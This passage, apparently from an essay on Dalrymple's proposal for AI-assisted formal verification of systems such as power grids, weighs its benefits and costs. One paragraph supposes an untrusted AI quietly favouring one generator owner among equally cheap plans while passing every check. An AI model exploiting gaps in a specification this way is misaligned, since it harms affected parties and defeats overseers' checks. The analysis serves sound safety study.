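Proponents can answer that the goal was a general workflow, not a better schedule for three generators. In Dalrymple's thesis, AI helps experts write the model and searches for the proof, and a small, trusted program checks the result. Nobody would have to trust the AI that found the plan, and the same workflow could apply to a grid, a medical device or a clinical trial.

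Solver users have had less need for this protection. A commercial solver can make mistakes, but it has no reason to favour one correct plan over another, while an untrusted AI might. Plans with the same total cost can give a generator's owner very different profits, as the section on grid practice showed. An AI could favour the same owner every time, and each plan would still pass the feasibility check and come with a valid proof of optimality. Preventing this would require adding a rule for choosing between equally cheap plans. The workflow therefore protects people only from harms that the specification covers, and an untrusted AI makes omissions more dangerous.

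Proponents also expect to model a wider range of systems. The planned language would combine many existing kinds of model, including differential equations, random processes and neural networks. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, and a vaccine changes the course of the epidemic. Operations researchers could build a joint model of the epidemic and the grid, but they would usually do so as a separate project. The toolkit is meant to let different experts maintain the two models while still proving properties of the combined system.

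In her revision of Dalrymple's thesis, Ammann describes the goal as making more kinds of systems verifiable and bringing verified results closer to real use. She acknowledges the unresolved assumption that AI agents can speed up this work substantially without anyone having to trust them blindly. How much the agents help will still depend on how reliable they are.

Dalrymple and colleagues also expect guarantees to take less work with repeated use, because developers could verify many AI systems against the same specifications. Suppose it takes ten days to write and audit a model of a grid, and half a day to verify each new controller against it. Testing a controller without a model takes three days. Verification then takes less total time from the fifth controller onwards. If the grid changes so often that each new controller also requires two days of updates to the model, verification takes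 less total time only from the 21st controller onwards.

AI could change this calculation by reducing the time needed to build the model. If it cut the initial ten days to two, and the grid did not change, verification would take less time from the first controller onward. But the two days would have to include the audit, and people would still have to do much of the audit themselves.
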